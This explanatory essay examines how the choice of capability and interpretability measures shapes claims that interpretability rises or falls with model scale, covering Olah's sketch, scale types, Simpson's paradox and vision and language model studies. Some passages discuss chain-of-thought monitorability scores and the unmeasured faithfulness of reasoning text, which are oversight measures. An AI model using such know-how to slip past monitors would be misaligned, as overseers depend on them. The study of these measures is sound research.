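# Choosing a capability measure for claims about how interpretability changes with scale

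## What does it mean to say that interpretability changes with capability?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose how a network trains, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will do. AI developers hope to use interpretability to find hidden faults in a model before they release it, so it matters whether interpretability gets harder or easier as models grow more capable. Researchers have argued for both views, and one well-known sketch shows models becoming harder to understand, then easier, then harder again.

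Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, drew that sketch. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes it most fully. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah replied in a comment that it was pretty accurate.

The graph plots interpretability against "model strength". Simple models, at the far left, are easy to interpret because anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Interpretability then dips for somewhat stronger models, in the "valley of confused abstractions". Olah's theory was that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled concepts that only approximate them. As models get stronger still, their concepts become clearer and interpretability rises. His example was that the image classifier InceptionV1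 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. He expected interpretability to keep rising until around human-level performance, then fall as models' concepts stayed crisp but became alien to people.

Hubinger concluded that, if the curve is roughly right, interpretability should remain useful up to human-level AI, though perhaps not far beyond. He also doubted the curve's final fall, which he thought was an artefact of having an unaided human do the interpreting. If that person had AI assistance, the curve might level off or keep rising.

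The horizontal axis had no unit, and its only landmark was human performance. The vertical axis was also poorly defined. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve, Olah answered that he could only speculate without examining it. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could grasp them with effort. He expected abstractions along the downward slope to take more and more effort to understand. The height of the curve therefore stands for two different quantities, the crispness of concepts on the way up and the effort of learning them on the way down.

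Daniel Filan, in a later review of Hubinger's post, thought the evidence for the rise in interpretability was weak. He argued that image classifiers may appear to use concepts close to human ones, but nobody had worked out how the networks construct them, and a wide enough search for the image that most strongly activates a given neuron turns up bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. He added that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to find ordinary human concepts in the wiring of a brain.

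### What Olah later said about the graph

In a comment under a post of December 2022, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017, as a vague intuition. He did think there was some empirical trend behind it, and listed the models he had in mind:

- A network with no hidden layer, trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), is easy to understand.
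- An MNIST network with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks trained on MNIST or on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet is noticeably more interpretable, with quite a few neurons that people can make sense of.
- InceptionV1 seems more interpretable still.

He described these observations as qualitative and unsystematic. The entries also differ in more than strength. Between the second and the fourth, the task changes from digits to photographs of many kinds of object, and the depth and design of the networks change too. Even if every judgement on the list is right, we can't conclude from it that strength caused the differences in interpretability.

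Olah himself offered rival explanations, and they turn on the notion of a feature. In the usage of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a feature is a structure in a network's internal activity that tracks some concept and also influences what the network does with that concept. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network encodes many more features than its activity has dimensions. A single neuron would then take part in several unrelated features, and looking at neurons one at a time would mislead. With those terms in hand, the candidates are these:

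- Weak models cannot express the right concepts and fall back on a mixture of bad heuristics, which are more complicated than the right answer. This was the original idea.
- Overfitting, where a network fits the accidents of its training examples and misses what they have in common, makes features harder to read. Larger image datasets are harder to overfit, so AlexNet and InceptionV1 may owe their clarity to their data.
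- Superposition hides the features, and the later image models happen to have less of it.
- Overfitting makes superposition worse. A feature that detects one particular training example is almost never active, and rarely active features are the easiest to pack together.
- The trend is a peculiarity of vision models, or only of the ones Olah was studying.

He suspected a mixture of several of these, with superposition as the main factor in language models, where features tend to be active less often than in vision models. But Barez and colleagues point out that neurons that respond to unrelated things do not by themselves prove superposition, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

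The explanations also imply different quantities for the horizontal axis. If weak models lack the right concepts, the axis should measure something like capacity. If overfitting is the cause, it should measure the amount and difficulty of the data relative to the network, and a bigger network trained on the same small dataset could well be harder to interpret. If superposition is the cause, it should measure the number of features per neuron. "Model strength" covers all three, which is why the sketch could seem right to people who meant different things by the term.

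### Nanda's objection, and why nobody could settle it

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, did not believe in the valley, at least for language. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reproduces his exchange with the post's author. Olah had found tiny image models really hard to interpret. But researchers later found that tiny transformers (the transformer is the standard design for language models) are fairly easy to interpret, and that a one-layer transformer is easier than a large one. Nanda thought image networks and language models had different curves.

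The author replied that the original curve could fit all this. One-layer transformers might be the language equivalent of linear regression, high on the left-hand slope. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, might lie near the bottom of the valley, and the largest models might not have crossed it yet. One commenter put the early peak at a sparse bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, with every later model deeper in the valley.

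Nanda's view and the reply both imply that, among the models they mention, smaller ones are easier to interpret than larger ones. They differ only about what happens as capability increases further, when the reply predicts that interpretability will eventually improve. Any model that proves hard to interpret can be described as "not past the valley yet", because the reply gives no number for where the improvement should begin. Human performance doesn't settle this, since the author already regarded GPT-3 as superhuman in some respects and could not say what that implied for the graph. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies a quantity and a value, for instance that the improvement begins before a certain amount of training. A hard-to-interpret model trained beyond that amount would then count against the claim.

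### Quantities for the horizontal axis

Several quantities could serve as the capability measure. One is model size, which usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Another is the number of training tokens, which measures how much text the model learned from. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.

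Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, combines parameter count and the number of training tokens. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the product of the two. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds that interpretability metrics improve with compute in models designed to be interpretable. One of its models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 6.5 × 10²² operations.

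Parameters, tokens and compute describe what goes into a model, while loss describes how well the trained model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that always split its probability evenly between eight tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. A lower loss is better, and researchers usually measure loss on text held out from training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, and it comes closer than loss to what people ordinarily mean by ability.

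### Measures for the vertical axis

"Interpretable" needs a number as much as "strong" does, and researchers have several. They do not measure the same thing.

The most direct way to measure interpretability is to have people make predictions about a model. For example, an experimenter shows volunteers some inputs that strongly activate a neuron and some that barely do, then asks which of two new inputs will activate it. Barez and colleagues generalise this as explanation utility, which is the probability that a person correctly predicts a model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the probability without one. They subtract the second probability because people can guess some behaviour correctly without an explanation. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may not be clear to anyone else.

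Scored explanations replace the volunteers with a language model, which reads the inputs that most activate a feature and writes a short description of them. A second model then predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active, and the score measures how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. This method can score far more features than volunteers could. However, the score can also rise when the explaining model improves, even if the model under study (the subject model) has not changed. A curve built from these scores should therefore use the same explaining model throughout.

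Reconstruction error belongs to a particular tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes in a subject model's internal activity, *h*, and rewrites it as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form it trains by minimising

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the reconstructed activity, *z* is the list of feature strengths and λ sets how heavily to penalise using many features at once. The first term rewards accuracy and the second sparsity. What the dictionary fails to rebuild is activity that nobody has explained. Researchers report it either as the fraction of variance left over or as "loss recovery": they put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activity and see how much of its predictive skill survives, on a scale where 0 means deleting the activity and 1 means leaving it alone.

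Loss recovery can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting one layer's activity raises it to 10, and the reconstruction gives 2.4. Recovery is then 7.6 out of 8, or 95%, even though a loss difference of 0.4 is large between language models. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, converted such gaps into compute. By his extrapolation, inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. His conversion is also useful here because it measures how much a tool misses in a unit from the capability axis.

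Interpretability can also be measured by the size of a model's circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, drawn as nodes joined by edges. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, freezing each deleted node at its average activity. They then counted the remaining edges and took the geometric mean over the tasks. In one of their models, the quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. They measured capability by loss on the training distribution, so theirs is one of the few studies with a definite unit for both interpretability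 and capability.

A circuit can be small and still not be understood, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy. They also interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, which took a researcher about one working day per task. Their best evidence of understanding came from a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. The circuit averages over the preceding tokens, so they predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause the model to get the depth wrong. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

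The last measure, monitorability, needs no access to a network's internals. It is how well an observer can use what a model shows to predict properties of its behaviour. One example of what a model shows is its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out in ordinary language before they answer. A common score, set out in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies the share of cases with some property that a monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same monitor for the two language models it compares this way.

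In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Neither grade measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and they argue that nobody can yet measure this directly. Five reasoning models all scored between 95% and 100% on both grades, so the scores barely distinguish the models. The scores are also hard to compare across levels of capability, because Emmons and colleagues graded only questions that a model had answered correctly. This was sensible for their purpose, since it kept confused reasoning from contaminating the result, but a stronger model answers more and harder questions correctly,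 so the set of graded texts changes with capability.

Whether one model is less interpretable than another can depend on which of these measures is used. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that drafts a whole block of text and refines it over many steps. Between steps, the model passes along vectors that people cannot read directly. The paper computes the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something interpretable. If the vectors count as unreadable, this depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model. But the paper also shows that a few likely tokens per position can replace the vectors with no loss of performance. If that makes the vectors readable, the ratio drops to 1.1. The two models scored about the same on monitorability,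 but Engels and colleagues consider it harder to reconstruct how DiffusionGemma arrives at its text, because every token can change at every step.

### Share understood and total understood

All of these measures also leave unclear whether interpretability means the fraction of a model's capabilities that researchers understand or the total number they understand. A commenter on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* suggested that Olah's curve might reappear for language models if the vertical axis showed "total interpretable capabilities". Researchers can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. As models grow, the fraction understood could shrink towards zero while the total rises.

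Suppose researchers can explain all ten behaviours of a toy model and 500 of the 10,000 behaviours of a large one. The share understood has fallen from 100% to 5%, but the number understood has risen fifty-fold. The share falls while the number rises whenever understanding grows more slowly than capability. A third quantity, the number not understood, can grow even when the share understood rises. If a model with 100 behaviours, 10 of them explained, is replaced by one with 1,000 behaviours, 200 of them explained, the share understood doubles and the number understood grows twentyfold, but the number not understood rises from 90 to 800. Barez and colleagues mean this third quantity when they write of an "interpretability gap" that risks widening with scale. There is no agreed way to count behaviours, and real studies count something more manageable, such as variance, neurons or weights.

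Whether interpretability changes with capability can depend on what a study counts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores explanations of single weights in models trained to have mostly zero weights. It concludes that a large fraction of the weights in such models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary dense models. That fraction includes the zero weights, which do nothing and need no explanation. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so about 99.9% of the weights would count as explained without any analysis. The more informative result in *Individual Parameters* is that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can also be explained.

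Which quantity matters depends on the purpose, and the post that introduced the curve had at least two. One was auditing, which means searching a model for problems before deployment. An auditor has to worry about both the share explained and the remainder, since a fault can be in any part nobody has explained. The other was what Olah called microscope AI, which means learning about the world by looking inside a trained model. Each newly explained mechanism helps with that, however much remains unexplained. Nanda's one-layer transformers would be near the top of a graph for auditing and near the bottom of one for microscope AI.

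## How can the choice of axis change the answer?

After scoring a set of models on one interpretability measure, researchers still have to choose a capability measure for the horizontal axis. That choice can turn a rising curve into a falling one. The effect depends mainly on whether different capability measures put the models in the same order.

### Stretching the axis and reordering the models

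When two capability measures rank the models identically, switching between them changes only the horizontal spacing between models, as when a plot changes from compute to the logarithm of compute. Each model keeps its interpretability score and its neighbours, so the curve keeps the same peaks and valleys in the same order. Its slopes and curvature change because they depend on the spacing.

Calculus makes this exact for a smooth curve. Let *I*(*x*) be interpretability as a function of one capability measure, *x*, and let *u* = *g*(*x*) be a second measure that always increases with the first. Plotted against *u*, the curve has

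slope = *I*′ / *g*′

curvature = (*I*″ − *I*′*g*″/*g*′) / (*g*′)²

Because *g*′ is positive, the slope keeps its sign. The curvature can change sign wherever *I*′ is not zero, so a decline that steepens on one axis may level off on the other. At a peak or a valley, *I*′ is zero and the extra term disappears, so a peak on one axis is also a peak on the other.

A measure that reorders the models can change the answer more. Suppose four models, from least to most capable, have interpretability scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so the curve peaks at the third. If another capability measure swaps the last two models, the scores become 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the curve rises throughout.

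Much larger swaps occur in practice. *FormInv* (2026) tests whether models give consistent answers to mathematics problems after rewording. GPT-4o tied for first among nine models when the rewording changed the order of a comparison, but came seventh when it spelled out a definition. Claude Sonnet moved from seventh to third. The study's most extreme reversals involve sets of only 24 and 26 problems, so the exact ranks are not very reliable, but both tests belong to the same benchmark and measure much the same skill.

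The well-known "double descent" curve in machine learning got its shape partly from its horizontal axis. In double descent, a model's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as its parameter count grows. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the evidence for it outside deep learning. In one of the experiments it re-examined, researchers first added parameters by letting a single decision tree grow more leaves. Once the tree could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. The second descent began exactly where they switched methods.

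Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by making the switch at a different point. When they plotted error against an estimate of how many parameters each method effectively uses on new examples, the double descent became an ordinary U-shaped curve. Their argument covers trees, boosting and linear regression, but leaves open whether the same is true of deep networks. Still, Olah's list of image models may have a similar problem, since the models differ in more than strength.

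### One law, three trends

An invented example shows how a trend can depend on the path that developers take. Let interpretability follow the law

*I* = 0.5 − 0.1 log₁₀(*P*/10⁸) + 0.1 log₁₀(*D*/10⁹)

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters lower the score by 0.1, and ten times as many tokens raise it by 0.1. A model with 10⁸ parameters and 10⁹ tokens scores 0.5, and its training compute, 6*PD*, is 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A developer can raise that compute a hundredfold in several ways:

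| How compute grows 100-fold | Parameters | Tokens | Interpretability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in parameters | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| All in tokens | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Tenfold in each | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 0 |

A plot against compute would show a decline in the first case, a rise in the second and a flat line in the third. Three research groups could publish these plots and reach conflicting conclusions, even though the same law describes all their models. On a shared plot, the three larger models would line up vertically, because each took 6 × 10¹⁹ operations to train.

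Substituting *D* = *C*/6*P*, where *C* is compute, shows what the compute axis hides:

*I* = 0.4 + 0.1 log₁₀(*C*/6) − 0.2 log₁₀ *P*

At fixed compute, a model with ten times the parameters scores 0.2 lower. Half of that loss comes from its size and half from being trained on a tenth as many tokens.

The same law can also produce a peak. If a developer increases tokens a hundredfold and then parameters a hundredfold, interpretability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then falls back to 0.5. The plot against compute peaks at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations because the developer switched from adding tokens to adding parameters there, not because anything special happens to a model at that point. The tree experiment made a similar switch, from adding leaves to adding trees.

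Using parameter count as the axis doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Along the path where parameters and training tokens both grow tenfold, interpretability stays flat against parameter count too, even though adding parameters alone lowers it. That effect is visible only among models trained on the same number of tokens. A study can separate the effects of parameters and tokens by varying both and fitting them jointly, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does with real interpretability metrics.

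### Order and distance

Places in a race form an ordinal scale, in which numbers give only an order. The runner in second place may have finished just behind the winner and a minute ahead of the runner in third. Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, where equal differences in the number mean equal differences in temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86.

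The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced this classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), defining each type of scale by the changes it can undergo without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any transformation that preserves order. An interval scale allows only a change of unit and zero point, *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Stevens's test for an interval scale is to square or cube the numbers. If they still serve their purpose, the scale is not an interval scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another. Length is on a ratio scale but Celsius temperature is not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

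Claims about interpretability and capability need different types of scale:

| Claim | Capability axis needs | Interpretability measure needs |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models are clearer | Order | Order |
| Interpretability peaks at an intermediate capability | Order | Order |
| The peak lies halfway between two named models | Equal intervals | Order |
| Interpretability is falling faster as capability grows | Equal intervals | Equal intervals |
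| A model twice as capable is half as interpretable | True zero | True zero |

To see how much "falling faster" depends on spacing, take four invented models and place them on three capability scales that agree completely about their order:

| Model | Interpretability | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.84 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0.76 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

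On scale 1, the loss of interpretability per unit of capability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and then 0.08, so the decline is accelerating. On scale 2, it stays at 0.02, so the decline is steady. On scale 3, it falls from 0.02 to about 0.013 and then 0.009, so the decline is slowing.

The choice of scale also changes forecasts. Suppose the next model falls at 5, 16 and 41 on the three scales, continuing the pattern on each. Extending the last segment of each curve in a straight line then gives predicted scores of 0.68, 0.60 and 0.52. The lowest forecast, 0.52, comes from the scale on which the decline appeared to be slowing.

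Parameters, tokens and operations are counts with true zeros, so they avoid this difficulty when the claim is about those quantities themselves. For example, "Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the score by 0.1" is a sound claim that anyone can check. Replacing "compute" with "capability" makes it doubtful, because nobody has shown that equal steps in compute, or in its logarithm, are equal steps in capability.

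Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes this point against every popular measure of AI progress. He writes about graphs with capability on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal one, but his argument applies equally when capability is on the horizontal axis. He argues that measuring most abilities relies on two links, one between the test score and the trait the test measures, and one between that trait and what people care about. Loose but positive links can preserve order, but both links must be close to exact to preserve equal intervals. For example, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

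His most striking case uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every extra minute represented the same gain in capability, that one version change would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is about 1.3 doublings. Both axes put the two models in the same order, but an interpretability curve would look very different on each. A capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, does have a definite spacing, but that spacing depends largely on a logistic curve assumed in the index's statistical model.

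Some statements about distance are still useful. Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one, even for something as hard to quantify as democracy. Stevens likewise conceded that treating ordinal numbers as if they had equal intervals often gives useful results. A reasonable rule is to redraw the curve with the axis stretched in a few plausible ways. The claim that interpretability falls faster and faster has some support if the pattern appears in every version, but very little if a logarithmic axis reverses it.

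### Model families and release dates

Even a perfect capability scale would not show that capability causes a change in interpretability, because a third factor (a confounder) may affect both. Two obvious candidates are a model's release date and its family, meaning the line of related models from one developer.

Models in the same family tend to share a design, training data and a training method, any of which could affect interpretability. They also behave somewhat alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 language models, looking for pairs that gave the same unusual answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the set, 56 had a relative as their closest match, against about 43 expected by chance. The resemblance is moderate and concerns answers, not internal workings, but it suggests that ten models from two families provide less evidence than ten unrelated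 ones.

Release date is harder to separate from capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports Kendall correlations between the two, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between release date and success with the largest tested budget was 0.944 on hacking challenges, 0.867 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 0.067 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. On FrontierMath, this means the newer model did better in about 93% of pairs, ties aside. On benchmarks like the first two, a plot of interpretability against capability is nearly a plot of interpretability against time, and developers change many other things over time.

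*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, but could not separate gains in capability from changes in how the company trained its models to respond to people. The paper acknowledges this problem but doesn't claim to solve it, because outsiders cannot retrain a company's models with only one part of the training changed.

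Pooling families can even reverse a trend. Here are two invented families, measured on one capability scale:

| Capability | Family A | Family B | Average of the models present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | – | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Within each family, interpretability falls by 0.05 with every unit of capability, but a straight line fitted to all eight models rises by about 0.04 per unit. Family B is both more capable on average and much more interpretable, so the pooled line mostly reflects the difference between the families. The averages in the last column also dip at 2, although neither family's scores do.

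This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two quantities appears, disappears or reverses when someone divides a population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with coffee and intelligence tests. Each person scores slightly worse after more coffee, yet the line through everyone's results rises steeply, because more educated people both drink more coffee and score higher. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that the paradox also occurs in text generated by language models, where more probable texts can be individually better even though collections with higher average probability have lower average quality.

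Pooling model families can reverse a trend only if family is related to both capability and interpretability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which the chance of a reversal was at most about 3% in randomly generated tables. That result is not very reassuring here, because model families are far from random. A new family usually has both more capability and a different design. Pooling can also exaggerate or hide a trend without reversing it. The best protection is to study the same range of capability in every family, so that family and capability are no longer related. If that isn't possible, researchers can fit a separate starting level for each family and compare only the slopes.

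Dividing the data into groups can also mislead. Between 1992 and 2002, average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell among students with every grade average from A+ to C, but the overall average rose from 501 to 516. Schools had begun to give higher grades, so the best students in each group moved into the group above. The overall average was the better guide to how students were doing. Similarly, comparing only models that their developers call "small" would mislead if the meaning of "small" changed from year to year.

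The choice also depends on the question. Trends within families show whether greater capability makes a given design harder to understand. Predicting how interpretable next year's models will be also requires considering which family they will come from. In the invented table, a developer who moves from family A to family B at equal capability gains 0.40 in interpretability, which exactly offsets the loss from eight units of capability progress within a family.

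### Five tests of a capability measure

These problems suggest five questions to ask of any quantity that someone proposes for the horizontal axis.

1. Does it order models sensibly? Since one swap can remove a peak, small differences matter. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that scores of 86% and 84% on an exam benchmark do not establish which model is more capable, partly because the gap may be noise. Sometimes there is no single right order. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes one model that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's easier problems and 20% of the hardest, and another that solves 60% and 5%. Which of them is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

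2. Does it compare models across families? Version numbers fail this test. They tell a reader that GPT-5 came after GPT-4, but not whether Claude 4 belongs to the left or right of either. A measure that works only within a family can still reveal a trend there, but it cannot place the whole field on one curve.

3. Does it cover both the small models that researchers take apart and the most capable models in use? Much of the detailed evidence about circuits comes from tiny transformers, while the practical worry concerns the frontier. A hard benchmark may give every small model zero, which would stack them all at one point on the axis and erase any early peak or valley. An easy one does the same to strong models at 100%. Early thermometers had a similar limitation, as Lewis notes, because mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure.

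4. Is it independent of the interpretability measure? If the same ingredient enters both numbers, arithmetic alone can produce a trend. Loss recovery, for instance, contains the subject model's own loss in its formula, so a plot of loss recovery against loss has the model's loss on both axes. The dependence can also come from selection, as when Emmons and colleagues graded only the reasoning behind correct answers.

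5. Does it allow projection? A forecaster has to say where a future model will fall on the axis before anyone can test it. Developers plan parameters, tokens and compute in advance, whereas a benchmark score is known only after training and can't rise above 100%. The relationship with interpretability must also hold beyond the models that established it. In the three-path example, a trend fitted to a developer who adds only tokens would fail as soon as that developer began to add parameters.

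## What does parameter count show?

Parameter count is easy to use as a capability measure. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, and many developers release a model in several sizes, so a researcher can apply one interpretability tool to each size and plot the results. These results conflict on the direction of the trend. The largest studies of image models find that scale has not made them easier to interpret, while in language models the trend depends heavily on the tool.

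### Image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether people find the units (single neurons or channels) of larger image classifiers easier to understand. Their nine models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The models also differ in design, in training data (1 million images for some, 400 million for others) and in whether they were trained to be robust to images altered to fool a classifier.

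Volunteers took the prediction test described earlier. They saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as examples and chose between two new images, so guessing would score 50%. The examples were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. The experiment covered 767 units and produced more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

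With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the set. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these interpretability scores did not improve with model size, dataset size, accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, or how closely a model's decisions resemble people's. As ImageNet accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, scores from photographs showed no trend and scores from synthetic images fell.

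These four views use the same scores, so they aren't four independent findings. When the scores are nearly equal, reordering the models can't produce much of a trend. The task may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the models, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. Nobody ran the harder version on all nine models.

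The study begins with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which is the last model in Olah's observed rise in interpretability. The study is therefore evidence against a continued rise among later models, but it can't test whether interpretability rose from small MNIST networks to InceptionV1. Parameter count would be a poor axis for that test because it falls in the last step of Olah's rise, from AlexNet to InceptionV1. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, nearly nine times as many as InceptionV1.

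In a follow-up study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the volunteers with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The program made the same two-way choice, and its average scores for models correlated with the human ones at 0.98. They then used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

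The sequel also found that units in wider layers tend to be more interpretable. This matters for parameter count because a developer can add parameters either by widening layers or by adding layers. Zimmermann and colleagues take the result as a hint that widening layers improves interpretability and adding layers does not, though they warn that width may correlate with other factors, such as a layer's depth.

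Not all automated measures give the same result. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clear and how mixed the concepts in a network's components appear. Among convolutional models (the older type of image network, which includes GoogLeNet), it finds that smaller and less accurate ones are usually less interpretable. Vision transformers also score low, so pooling the two types could hide a rise in interpretability within one of them.

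A more basic problem with the two-choice task is that people can beat chance with almost no information about the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) repeated the task for two of the original models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating images still let them rule out a wrong answer. Using these scores as baselines reverses the order of the two models. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own.

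Since only two baselines are known, we can't tell how the nine models would rank after correction. The automated score is modeled on the same task, so it may have the same fault. I would therefore put little weight on small differences in either study, including GoogLeNet's lead.

Colin and colleagues designed a replacement in which people click on the part of a new image where they expect a feature to be active. They tested six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Two of the six have the same design and training method but differ in size. The larger scored 86 and the smaller 80.3, where 50 is chance. The five models of the larger size ranged from 71 to 86. In this small sample, training method made more difference than size.

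### Neurons and dictionaries in language models

The best-known result for language models is that explanation scores fall as parameter count rises. It comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the scored explanations described earlier. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of neurons and predicted their activity from them, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

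The researchers varied the sizes of the subject model and the explaining model separately. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of lecture notes on the work, reports that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows and improve slowly as the explaining model grows. A group that enlarged both models together might therefore see no trend.

The decline has at least two possible causes besides size itself. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. If so, a model's average score would depend partly on how its neurons are spread across layers. Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to explain. Scores were low even in GPT-2, where only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring 0.8 or more. When the researchers searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Some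 rise was inevitable because the search selected for high scores, but the result shows that the layer contained structure that was missed by explaining neurons one at a time.

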